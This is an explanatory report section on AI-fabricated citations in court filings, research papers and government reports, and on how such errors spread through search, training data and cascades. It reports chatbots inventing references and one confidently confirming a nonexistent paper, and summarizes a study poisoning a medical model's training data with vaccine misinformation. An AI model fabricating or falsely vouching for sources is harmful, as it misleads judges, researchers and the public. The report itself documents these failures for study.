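### Have later courts followed a fabricated case?

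No court in the cases described here followed a fabricated case because an earlier court had cited it. The trial court in *Shahid* took its two fabricated cases from a party's filing, not from another judge's decision. *Cousins* stayed in a published order for over a year, but nothing in the Fifth Circuit's decision suggests that other courts had cited it. The closest example of reuse is the Outlook lawsuit, where the errors were misrepresented sources and the opposing lawyers objected before the judge could rely on them.

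The errors in these orders also could not spread easily, because Neals and Wingate are trial judges, whose decisions bind no other court. A fabricated case in a ruling by a state's highest court would be far more dangerous, but more people review such rulings before they are issued, and lawyers read them more closely.

However, searching for the names of fabricated cases would miss some of their influence. A later judge who trusted Wingate's order could repeat a statement that *Cousins* supported there but cite only the order, which is real. The name *Cousins* would then not appear, just as the courts that quoted "frightening and high" cited the Supreme Court and not the magazine article. Finding such a case would require tracing what courts have said as well as what they have cited, which is much more work.

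### How much opposing lawyers catch

Opposing lawyers are the main reason to think that the problem will stay contained. They are paid to find faults, and an invented case is an unusually embarrassing fault for the other side. Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to expose the cases in *Mata*, and Mississippi's lawyers took two days to report errors in Wingate's order. Lawyers in two separate lawsuits spotted the mistakes in Neals's opinion. Above the Law wrote that fake cases in lawyers' filings "get quickly caught by opposing counsel".

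The known fabricated citations are the ones someone caught, so the share that goes unnoticed cannot be estimated from them. To estimate it, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including filings in cases where nobody complained.

The reply also works only if there is an opposing lawyer. A defendant who does not respond to a lawsuit can lose by default, leaving only the judge and the judge's staff to check the winning side's citations. Shahid's divorce started similarly, with a notice she says she never had a fair chance to see. The fabricated cases came later, when she was contesting the decree. In an uncontested case, the same filing might never have reached an appeals court.

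People without lawyers are in a similar position. Many cannot pay for a legal database, and someone who has never read a court decision may not suspect that a confidently stated citation is false. Currier, who writes a blog on ethics, quotes a commentary on *Shahid* that had predicted this combination of an unrepresented litigant who misses a fake case and a judge who "rubberstamps one side's proposed order". Free case-law sites have made checking cheaper, and Schwartz admitted that he knew of some, but a person still has to think of using them.

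An opponent who can win on another ground may also not bother to object, like the county in the Florida developer's case. Even when someone catches an error, the court may not remove it. Mississippi's lawyers got most of Wingate's order rewritten, but the new version still cited *Cousins*.

Finally, both sides may use AI. For fabricated citations this is less worrying than it sounds, because two models rarely invent the same case, and an opponent who looks up the citation in a case-law database will still find nothing. But she might instead ask a chatbot whether the case is real, as Tay did with a nonexistent paper, and get a confident yes. Courts are also starting to check citations with AI. Neals and Wingate both said that the cite-checking tools in their chambers now include it, though their clerks are supposed to verify the results.

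With errors of substance, the adversarial check can fail completely, because two lawyers whose models give the same outdated deadline have nothing to dispute.

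## Fabricated references in research papers and official reports

No opposing lawyer checks a research paper for nonexistent references. But scientific references are easier to audit than court filings, because a few large databases list most published research and a computer can search them for every title a paper cites. In 2026, two research groups each reported checking about 100 million references this way.

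### Two large audits

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three are preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth is PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles. The team used a random tenth of its recent papers.

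They first searched for each title in two large catalogs of scholarly work and found no match for about 5% of references. Many of these were websites, news stories, or titles that the software had misread. A language model removed the non-academic items and helped repair the misread titles. The team then looked up the 1.54% that still had no match on Google Scholar.

Some of the remaining references were real but obscure, so Zhao's team did not try to decide which ones were fabricated. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022. The team took that level as the rate of ordinary errors and counted only the rise above it as fabricated. For example, if 1% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.3% have none now, the team would count 0.3% of all references as fabricated.

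By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That came to about 12,700 fabricated citations in one month. The team estimated 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year.

The errors were spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated among a few fraudsters who faked whole bibliographies. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Fabricated citations were also more common in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing.

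Topaz and colleagues instead looked for individual fabricated citations in nearly 2.5 million open-access papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Many references in these papers carry a PubMed ID, a number that identifies one article in PubMed. For each of these references, the team's software compared the title in the reference list with PubMed's title for that ID. If the two differed, a language model screened out harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles, and the software searched four databases for the cited title. The team counted a citation as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

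Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated citations among 97.1 million references, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but in one article about urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fake. CIDRAP reports that the same two researchers were core authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal, which together contained 15 fabricated citations. The team considered this consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, so careless use of chatbots may not explain every case.

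### Why the totals differ

Zhao's team estimated 8,140 fabricated citations in PubMed Central alone for August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Topaz's team found roughly one fabricated citation per 7,700 references checked in late 2025, while Zhao's team estimated one in 370 for August, a rate about twenty times as high.

The PubMed IDs probably account for most of this gap. PubMed gives numbers only to articles it lists, so a nonexistent article has none. Topaz's software could catch a fabricated citation only if the citation carried another article's number. A chatbot might have supplied that number, or a publisher's software might have attached it while looking for the closest match. A reader suggested the second explanation in a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*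 (2026). Topaz's team excluded the 23% of references without a number, describing them as mostly websites, books and reports, but this would also have excluded any fabricated citations without a number. The same commenter searched reference lists for works supposedly written by both a J. Doe and a J. Smith, which are common placeholder names, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles.

Three reviewers checked a sample of the audit's results without seeing the software's classifications, and found that 91% of the citations it had flagged as fabricated were. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged citations may be genuine. The team did not measure how many fabricated citations the software missed.

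Zhao's estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level, so if authors have started citing more material that the catalogs list poorly, the method would count the increase as fabrication. A chatbot that garbles the title of a real paper can also add to the excess, though the matching tolerated small differences. The estimate could be too low because the team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, even when the work itself was missing. The method could therefore miss fabricated citations that other authors had already copied, which matter most for the spread of errors.

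Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, object that both audits give only broad estimates, which nobody can attribute to AI without careful checking by hand. Zhao's figure is probably closer to the true number, while Topaz's method identifies particular papers that a publisher can investigate. Both groups saw the steepest growth begin in mid-2024, so the timing is better established than either total.

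The two teams explain the timing differently. Topaz's team points to the months between a paper's submission to a journal and its publication. But preprints appear much faster, and fabricated citations increased on the preprint servers at about the same time. Zhao's team suspects that the cause is newer AI tools that search the web and insert citations automatically. If that is right, giving models access to search did not solve the problem and may have encouraged authors to hand more of the work to AI.

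### Smaller samples checked by hand

A company called Grounded AI randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 from five large publishers, and its software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists at *Nature* then checked the 100 most suspicious. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that 65 of these cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 were unclear. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 holds for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them have the same problem. The real number is probably higher, because the software also flagged a few hundred publications that the journalists didn't check.

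Computer scientists have audited their own conferences, which publish much of the research in their field. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three series of conferences on language technology. They used software to flag suspicious references, then checked those by hand. They confirmed fabricated citations in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). Denny and colleagues confirmed three fabricated citations at the main conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

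Estimates of how many papers contain fabricated references depend heavily on what researchers count. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found at least two likely fabrications in about 5% of 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, studied eight conferences, including these two, and found at least one invalid citation in only 1.6% of 2025 papers. Xu's team checked only whether the cited titles existed. Russinovich's team also counted references that paired a real title with a substantially wrong author list, which probably explains much of the difference.

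Xu and colleagues also found invalid citations in 0.8–1.0% of papers in every year from 2020 to 2024. The rate barely changed when ChatGPT appeared, and some of the papers predate it, so people were already producing some of these references without AI. Any count that ignores those references will overstate how many AI caused.

### What gets past the checks

Volunteers and staff use software to help screen new arXiv submissions, but they do not set out to audit reference lists. Zhao's team obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that fabricated citations were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted papers. Moderators evidently reject many of the worst manuscripts for other reasons, but they accept far more papers than they reject, and the team estimated that 78.8% of fabricated citations got past moderation.

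Journals removed few of the fabricated citations that remained. Zhao's team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions that journals later published, and 85.3% of the fabricated citations were still there. The sample leaves out preprints that journals rejected, some perhaps because an editor noticed the references, so the figure only measures how often fabricated citations remain in papers that journals accept.

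In January 2026 Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references. She told Naddaf and Quill that she now runs checks she didn't run before 2025. Grounded AI says that its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. However, the company sells this software to publishers. Authors can also send a rejected paper to another journal.

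In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers (76.7%) said they did not check references thoroughly. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but the result fits Tay's account of peer review, in which no one is responsible for confirming that sources exist. Four in five of the surveyed reviewers had never suspected a fake reference in a paper they reviewed. Of the 94 researchers in the full survey, 41.5% admitted to pasting ready-made references into their papers without checking them.

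Pasted references can put the same mistake into many papers. Xu's team found 16 papers that cited a well-known machine-learning paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title. The team also found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, supplied that wrong title, so some or all of the authors may have taken it directly from there, independently of each other. Anyone using Simkin and Roychowdhury's method would instead conclude that most of them had copied it from each other.

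Fabricated citations seldom match one another, but Zhao and colleagues found that they share a bias toward prominent scientists. When a fabricated citation named a real scientist, that person had on average 69% more publications than scientists named in comparable real citations. Some evidence suggested that the genuine references in the same papers also favored prominent authors. If many researchers take suggestions from models with this bias, they may all overlook the same lesser-known work, much as researchers on muscle disease overlooked the six critical experiments, and a search for nonexistent titles would not reveal the omission.

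### Government and consultancy reports

In May 2025 a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not seem to exist, including some cited on anxiety in teenagers, drug advertising and the overuse of asthma medicine. The commission had also misrepresented real sources, such as a study of college students that it cited on children's sleep. Officials described the problems as formatting errors, issued a corrected version and said that the substance had not changed.

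The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalizes unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the 2025 report cited nonexistent works. The report also quoted a passage that does not appear in the court judgment it cited. Deloitte published a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded part of the fee. The government department said that the recommendations stayed the same.

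These assurances are weak evidence because they came from the organizations that had issued or commissioned the reports. The recommendations may have survived because other evidence supported them, or because the authors had never relied on the false sources. In the second case, a reader who took the long reference list as a sign of careful research was misled, even if every recommendation was sensible.

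Later that year, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described another Deloitte report, written for a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors. The report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. According to Retraction Watch, a World Bank paper on obesity contained at least 14 fake references.

South Africa withdrew its entire draft national policy on AI because it cited fake sources. The cabinet had approved the policy, Nozulela (2026) reports, and the government published the draft for comment on April 10, 2026. The news outlet News24 then discovered that some of the journals it cited did not exist. At least 10% of the academic references were fake, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The communications department at first maintained that this did not affect the policy's substance, African Insider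 reports, but the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on April 26. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failure was more than "a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. A notice dated June 12 made the withdrawal official, according to ITWeb (2026).

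In August, Langreo (2026) reported in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* that a federal judge had blocked new terms for US grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The Department of Health and Human Services had rewritten the terms to emphasize abstinence, and the new rules had already cut tens of millions of dollars from local programs. The judge found that the department had relied on nonexistent studies, apparently generated by AI, according to Vohnoutka (2026) in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) adds that the department also misinterpreted real studies.

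The law required the department to have evidence for its policy, and the department had relied on fake studies, so exposing them changed the outcome. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that the fabrications appeared where the department needed evidence and had none. The ruling does not settle whether teaching abstinence works, and the department could try again with real studies.

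In June 2026 the accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organizations said that its claims about them were untrue, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, attributed the mistakes to AI. The organizations could recognize these errors of substance because they knew what they had and hadn't done, but a false claim about asthma or the law doesn't describe anyone who could read it and object.

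### When a false reference matters

A statement can be true even if the reference cited for it is false. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fraudulent papers, learned in early 2026 that a paper in a dental journal had cited his work with a garbled reference. The reference listed *Nature* as the publisher of a preprint that he had never formally published. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a chatbot had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference to cite the real preprint.

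Even a long list of fabricated citations can start from real sources. *谁的锅* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references, and did not check the results. Most of the dozen or so references in the published version could not be found. But the authors presumably had real articles in mind when they collected the IDs, and those articles may well have supported what they wrote.

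The situation is worse when an author writes a claim first and then asks a chatbot for a source, as Topaz described to CBS News. The claim may still be true, but the author never looked at evidence for it in the literature. A reader who discovers that the source is fake should give the claim no more weight than the author's own word deserves. But readers can't tell this case from the *PNAS* case by looking at the published paper.

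How much a fabricated citation matters also depends on how the paper uses it. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, argue that references serve as data in literature reviews and in studies of citation patterns. If a review counts a nonexistent study as evidence, part of its data is fabricated. Fabricated citations were 57% more frequent in review articles than in other papers in Topaz's audit, and some have already appeared in systematic reviews, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*.

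Topaz told Retraction Watch that a paper with one or two incidental fake references may need only a correction, though publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers his team identified. Hosseini called the audit "simplistic" because it did not separate essential references from incidental ones. Without that distinction, the audit cannot show how many papers reached a wrong conclusion.

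Hosseini considers inaccurate or selective citation of real sources the "bigger and more important problem", and older evidence supports him. Baethge and Jergas found major errors, in which the source does not support the claim, in 8% of quotations. That is about thirty times Zhao's estimate for fabricated citations in PubMed Central, although Zhao's figure counts references rather than quotations. Most of the misrepresented sources would have passed both audits, because their titles are real.

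## How search engines and AI systems read errors back in

When a paper with a false reference appears, search engines index it, and AI companies may add it to their training data. The error can then feed back into the systems that produce or check later work. Someone who looks up the reference may find the paper that printed it and take that as confirmation. A later AI model may learn the false reference, or a false claim, from the same paper. Researchers have documented feedback through search in some detail, but there is much less evidence of feedback through training.

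### An article nobody wrote

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found that a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits cited an article of his that he had never written. The citation gave the title as "Education governance and datafication" and placed it in a 2021 issue of the *European Educational Research Journal*. Williamson had published in that journal and worked on all the subjects in the title. He describes the incident in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, a blog post that Pam (2026) reposted.

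A Google search turned up a second version, dated 2022, in a different journal and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson had written with Piattoeva before, but neither had written this article. He then found more papers citing it through Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work. The article had acquired a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

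Google Scholar can list such articles. It tries to match each reference in every paper it indexes to a work it already holds, and if it finds no match, it can build a record from the reference alone. These citation-only records usually have no abstract or link to a text, and they repeat any mistakes in the original references. Tay points out that they still accumulate citations, as records of real papers do. The Williamson and Piattoeva article had 43 citations when he examined it.

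The feature is useful because many real works exist only in print or on websites that Google Scholar does not index. Tay's blog posts, for example, have citation-only records because scholars have cited them. A researcher who finds two real authors, a plausible title and 43 citations could therefore reasonably assume that the article exists but is not indexed. If she cites it, the count may rise to 44 for the next person who finds the record.

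Google Scholar blocks most automated access, so chatbots usually can't read these records directly. But the records can spread to library catalogs, reference managers and academic social networks. Some publishing platforms also attach a library link to every reference, so a reader who clicks the link for a nonexistent work may reach what looks like a normal catalog page, with an offer to order a copy.

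This is the nonexistent paper that ChatGPT confirmed as real when Tay asked about it. As proof, it gave a page from another journal that had cited the article. A paid version of ChatGPT sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. Search can therefore bring warnings as well as errors into a chatbot's answers, though not reliably.

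An index can also wrongly match a garbled reference to a real work with a similar title. This gives the real work an undeserved citation, but it can also expose the mistake. Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac learned of the garbled reference to his preprint when Google Scholar notified him of the citation.

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and some of these works don't seem to exist. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of references to such apparently nonexistent works has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Some of the works are probably real but obscure, though that would not explain the rise. It is less clear how many authors are copying the references from each other or from Google Scholar, because similar models could also have given several of them the same reference.

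### Whether people or models invented it

Tay doubts that a chatbot started the Williamson and Piattoeva reference, because some papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The two researchers did publish on related topics in 2019 and 2020, and he thinks someone may have merged two of their works or misremembered one.

A nonexistent article can become widely cited without AI. The publisher Elsevier made up an article by "Van der Geer" and others to show authors how to format their references. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) found 398 citations of it in a commercial database, and *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reported more than 500.

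The dates of the papers citing Williamson and Piattoeva are weak evidence, however. Tay concedes that these papers come from very poor sources whose dates may be wrong. The two versions that Williamson quotes are dated 2021 and 2022, so a paper that really appeared in 2019 could hardly have cited them. It must have cited a version with an earlier date, or its own date is false.

*How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a later paper about this one reference (summarized in Digital Humanities Now), argues that models keep producing it afresh. A model asked for sources on data in school governance is likely to give Williamson as an author, a title made from the usual keywords and an education journal. The paper's author examined 137 papers and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases, while the other references combined the names, journals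 and dates differently. If most authors had copied the reference from each other, there should be more duplicates. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's physics example, a much larger share of the misprinted citations, 77%, repeated someone else's misprint, though the two figures measure somewhat different things.

The same author had AI write ten essays on the subject. About 9% of their references did not exist, and one of these exactly matched the most common version of the phantom reference, so a chatbot can still give it to a new writer. But if the chatbot had web access, it might have found the reference in one of the papers that cite it. The author also asked ChatGPT how it produces citations. It answered that it reconstructs them from learned patterns, which is probably true, although a model's description of its own workings is poor evidence.

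Other fabricated references show the same kind of recombination. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists made up of real surnames from the right field that match no actual paper, and titles that closely paraphrase real ones. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports that invented researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appear in the academic record. Models evidently produce some names more often than others. Naser found, however, that two models seldom invent the same title. That objection is weaker here than for most phantom references, because "Education governance and datafication" is little more than a list of Williamson's research interests.

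Several kinds of evidence could settle the question:

- Archived copies or publishers' registration records could show whether any paper cited the article before ChatGPT's release. One authentic example would make human error the likely origin, though later authors could still have received the reference from a chatbot.
- Researchers could ask models without web access for sources on the topic many times over. If a model whose training data predates the first known citation names this article, it can't have learned it from the papers that cite it.
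- Shared details that are hard to guess would point to copying. Two models might well pair the same author with the same title, but they would rarely pick pages 3515–3531 independently.

Both explanations may be partly right, since a person could have made the first mistake and chatbots many of the later ones. Deleting the Google Scholar record would help stop the spread if authors are finding the article there. But if models are generating the reference afresh, new papers will keep citing it even after the record and all earlier citations are gone.

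### Citogenesis on Wikipedia

Wikipedia had a version of this problem long before chatbots. Someone adds a claim without a source, a hurried journalist repeats it, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as the source. The web comic *xkcd* named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

As a joke in 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers and a university press book then used the name, as Eric Randall described in *The New Yorker* in 2014. By then the Wikipedia article cited one of the newspapers as evidence for it. Unlike most facts, a nickname can become true if enough people repeat it, much as common error once made law, but an article nobody wrote doesn't come to exist however often it is cited.

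In citogenesis, an error returns to Wikipedia only when a person chooses the newspaper article as a source. Google Scholar performs the equivalent step automatically when it turns a reference into a record. Wikipedia also keeps a dated public history of every edit, so anyone can check that Breves's joke came before the newspaper stories. A dispute like the one over Williamson's phantom is much harder to resolve because Google Scholar publishes no such history for its records.

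### Models trained on the output of models

Zhao and colleagues warn of a second loop. Future models could learn today's fabricated citations, because AI companies often train on the same open-access papers that the team audited. The team did not test this, and the paper they cite in support, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), is about a different and more general problem.

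Shumailov's team trained a series of models, each on data that the previous one had produced, and found that quality got worse from one generation to the next. They called this model collapse. Rare material disappears first because a limited sample often contains none of it, so the next model can't learn it.

A bell curve shows the effect in its simplest form. Draw *M* numbers from the curve, use them to estimate its mean and variance, then draw the next *M* numbers from the estimated curve. The standard estimate of the variance, which divides by *M*, is slightly too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/*M*. After *n* rounds the expected variance is therefore

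(1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ

times the original. With 100 numbers in each round, it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues saw something similar with a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

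Critics replied that developers have no reason to throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding new data to the old. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the error after *n* rounds is at most

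1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the first round's error. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round *n* the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its random errors add only about 1/*n*² to the variance. Experiments with small language models and with models that generate images and molecules showed the same contrast.

Two results from 2025 qualify this reply. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues let data accumulate but limited how much of it each new model could use, and quality declined slowly instead of collapsing. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed mathematically that, for some simple models, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop additional data from improving the results. The leading models have kept improving through 2026, even as AI-written text has spread across the web. Their developers select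 and filter training data, so this improvement shows that collapse is avoidable in practice but doesn't refute the theory.

### Learning one false claim

Model collapse is a general loss of quality and variety. A model can learn one false fact without losing either, and tests that don't cover that fact won't reveal the error. Keeping the original data prevents collapse but doesn't protect against false facts, because a developer who keeps outdated web pages also keeps their mistakes.

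Experiments have shown that models can learn individual false claims from training data. In a study titled *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), researchers inserted passages of made-up facts into a model's training text. Each exposure made the model more likely to complete those facts as written, but the effect faded as training on other text continued. Models can therefore retain a false claim that keeps recurring in their training text, though one that appears only once will usually have little lasting effect.

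In one experiment from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (short fragments of text) with misinformation about vaccines. Replacing just 0.001% of the data, or about 2,000 articles, raised the amount of harmful content the model produced by 4.8%. Yet the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a model can absorb falsehoods without those tests revealing it.

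These deliberate attacks involved far more repetition than a typical citation error gets. The Williamson and Piattoeva phantom may take up only one line in each of about a hundred papers. Tay thinks errors like this are too rare in training data to influence a model reliably, although he knows of no study that has tested this. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, starts from the similar idea that models reproduce highly cited papers more accurately because those papers appear more often in the training data. By this reasoning, a popular substantive error, such as the claim that opioids rarely cause addiction, is a much bigger risk than an obscure phantom.

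Outside such experiments, it is hard to tell whether a model learned a false claim in training or found it through search. A researcher at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease called "bixonimania" and posted two obviously bogus preprints about it that mentioned Starfleet Academy. Reuther writes in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* (2026) that major chatbots were diagnosing people with the disease within weeks, and that peer-reviewed papers later cited the preprints.

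A few weeks is very little time to train and release a new model, so the chatbots probably found the preprints by searching. To test whether a model learned a false claim in training, researchers would have to turn search off and compare models trained before and after the claim first appeared. They would also need to know what was in the training data, which the leading companies seldom disclose.

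## A model of how errors spread and when they die out

Epidemiologists describe the spread of an infection with the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people one patient infects. An outbreak grows when *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* stays below 1. For errors, *R* can stand for the average number of later documents that directly inherit an error from one document containing it.

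### A reproduction number for errors

Suppose that *k* later documents rely on a flawed claim. A share *c* of their authors check it, and each check exposes the error with probability *d*. An outside reviewer, such as an editor or an opposing lawyer, then catches a share *g* of the errors that remain. The reproduction number is

*R* = *k*(1 − *cd*)(1 − *g*)

Suppose three new documents reuse each document that contains the error (*k* = 3). One author in five checks the claim (*c* = 0.2) and nine checks in ten succeed (*d* = 0.9), so 82% of the new documents keep the error. The reviewer catches 15% of those (*g* = 0.15), which leaves about 70%. *R* is about 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the error spreads. The fifth round of reuse alone would put it into about 40 new documents.

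Changing only how authors check gives very different results:

| How authors check | *c* | *d* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five checks | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Everyone checks with an independent tool | 1 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Everyone checks with a tool that shares half the errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

With these values of *k* and *g*, an error dies out if *cd* is greater than about 0.61. Authors whose tool catches 90% of errors can skip the check almost a third of the time and still stop the spread. If the tool catches only 50%, the error keeps spreading even if they check every time.

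All of these inputs are assumptions, although two have some connection to data. The value of *c* roughly matches Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate of how many citers consulted the original, but people who look up a reference don't necessarily check the claim. The value of *g* comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that about 85% of the fabricated citations in a set of preprints survived into the journal versions. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of substantive errors than of fabricated citations, while opposing lawyers may catch a much larger share of fabricated cases than reviewers do of fabricated citations. The values of *k* and *d* are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *R* for any real court or journal, so the formula can help show which changes matter but can't predict how far an error will spread.

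Reuse is also very uneven, and the average doesn't show this. If exactly three later documents relied on each flawed one, an error would die out by chance only about 4% of the time. If instead one document in ten had thirty successors and the rest had none, the average would still be three and *R* would still be 2.1, but about 92% of errors would die out by chance, while a few would spread as widely as the misreadings of Porter and Jick's letter.

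A shared checking tool is more dangerous than an *R* of 1.3 suggests. That figure assumes the tool has a 50% chance of catching any given error each time someone uses it. But a tool that has learned the wrong deadline for a lawsuit will probably miss that mistake every time. Kim and colleagues saw the same problem when they used one model to grade others. In the extreme case, the tool always catches the same half of errors and never catches the rest. *R* is then 0 for the errors it catches and 2.55 for those it misses, compared with 2.1 when one author in five checks independently. By the fourth round of reuse, more new documents would contain errors than under those occasional checks, although there would be only half as many different errors. If the reviewer uses the same tool, *R* for the surviving errors rises to 3.

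Keeping *R* below 1 limits copying, but it doesn't prevent errors from entering separately. An error that enters one document ends up in an average of 1/(1 − *R*) documents, counting the first, or about 1.3 when *R* is 0.26. But if AI models give the same wrong answer to 100 authors who each use it in a document, the error ends up in about 134 documents, only about 34 of them through copying.

### Information cascades

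In the formula, a failure to check counts as neglect, but careful people can also have good reasons to follow a wrong answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how, using a model in which people choose one after another between two options. Each person has some private evidence and can see all earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them.

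In a legal version of the model, judges rule in turn on whether a statute allows a certain kind of lawsuit. The two answers are equally likely before anyone reads the statute, and each judge's own reading is right 70% of the time.

1. The first judge has nothing else to go on, so she follows her own reading.
2. The second judge can infer the first judge's reading from her ruling. If his own reading agrees, he rules the same way. If it doesn't, the two readings cancel out and he flips a coin.
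3. The third judge sees two rulings. If they conflict, they tell her nothing, and she follows her own reading as the first judge did. If they agree, they outweigh her reading, so she follows them even when she thinks the statute means the opposite.
4. The fourth judge realizes that the third would have followed the first two whatever she thought, so her ruling gives him no new information. He is in the same position as she was and follows too, as does every judge after him.

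The first two rulings are both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 59.5%, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases they conflict and the process starts again. Cascades therefore settle on the wrong answer with probability 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%.

A judge working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and a hundred judges in a cascade do only slightly better. If 25 judges read the statute separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. A cascade leaves nearly all of the judges' evidence unused, even though each judge behaves sensibly.

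Cascades are also fragile. A cascade effectively rests on two rulings, so a judge who understands this should be only about 75% confident in it, even if three hundred courts have joined. Someone with contrary evidence more reliable than that should break with the others. Bikhchandani and his co-authors point out that even a little new public information can reverse a cascade. But a lawyer who counts all three hundred rulings as separate opinions may dismiss that information.

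Judges also publish their reasons, unlike the people in the model. If everyone could see everyone else's evidence, enough contrary readings would eventually outweigh an early mistake. A written opinion lets later judges see that evidence if the judge explains how she read the statute. An opinion that only cites the two earlier cases gives later judges no more information than the bare ruling would.

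Now suppose the first two judges both rely on one AI model that is right 70% of the time. Their rulings never conflict, and the third judge mistakes their agreement for two independent readings. A cascade therefore always starts immediately, and it is wrong 30% of the time instead of 25%. But a more accurate model could easily make up for this loss of independence. If the shared model is right 90% of the time, only 10% of cascades are wrong.

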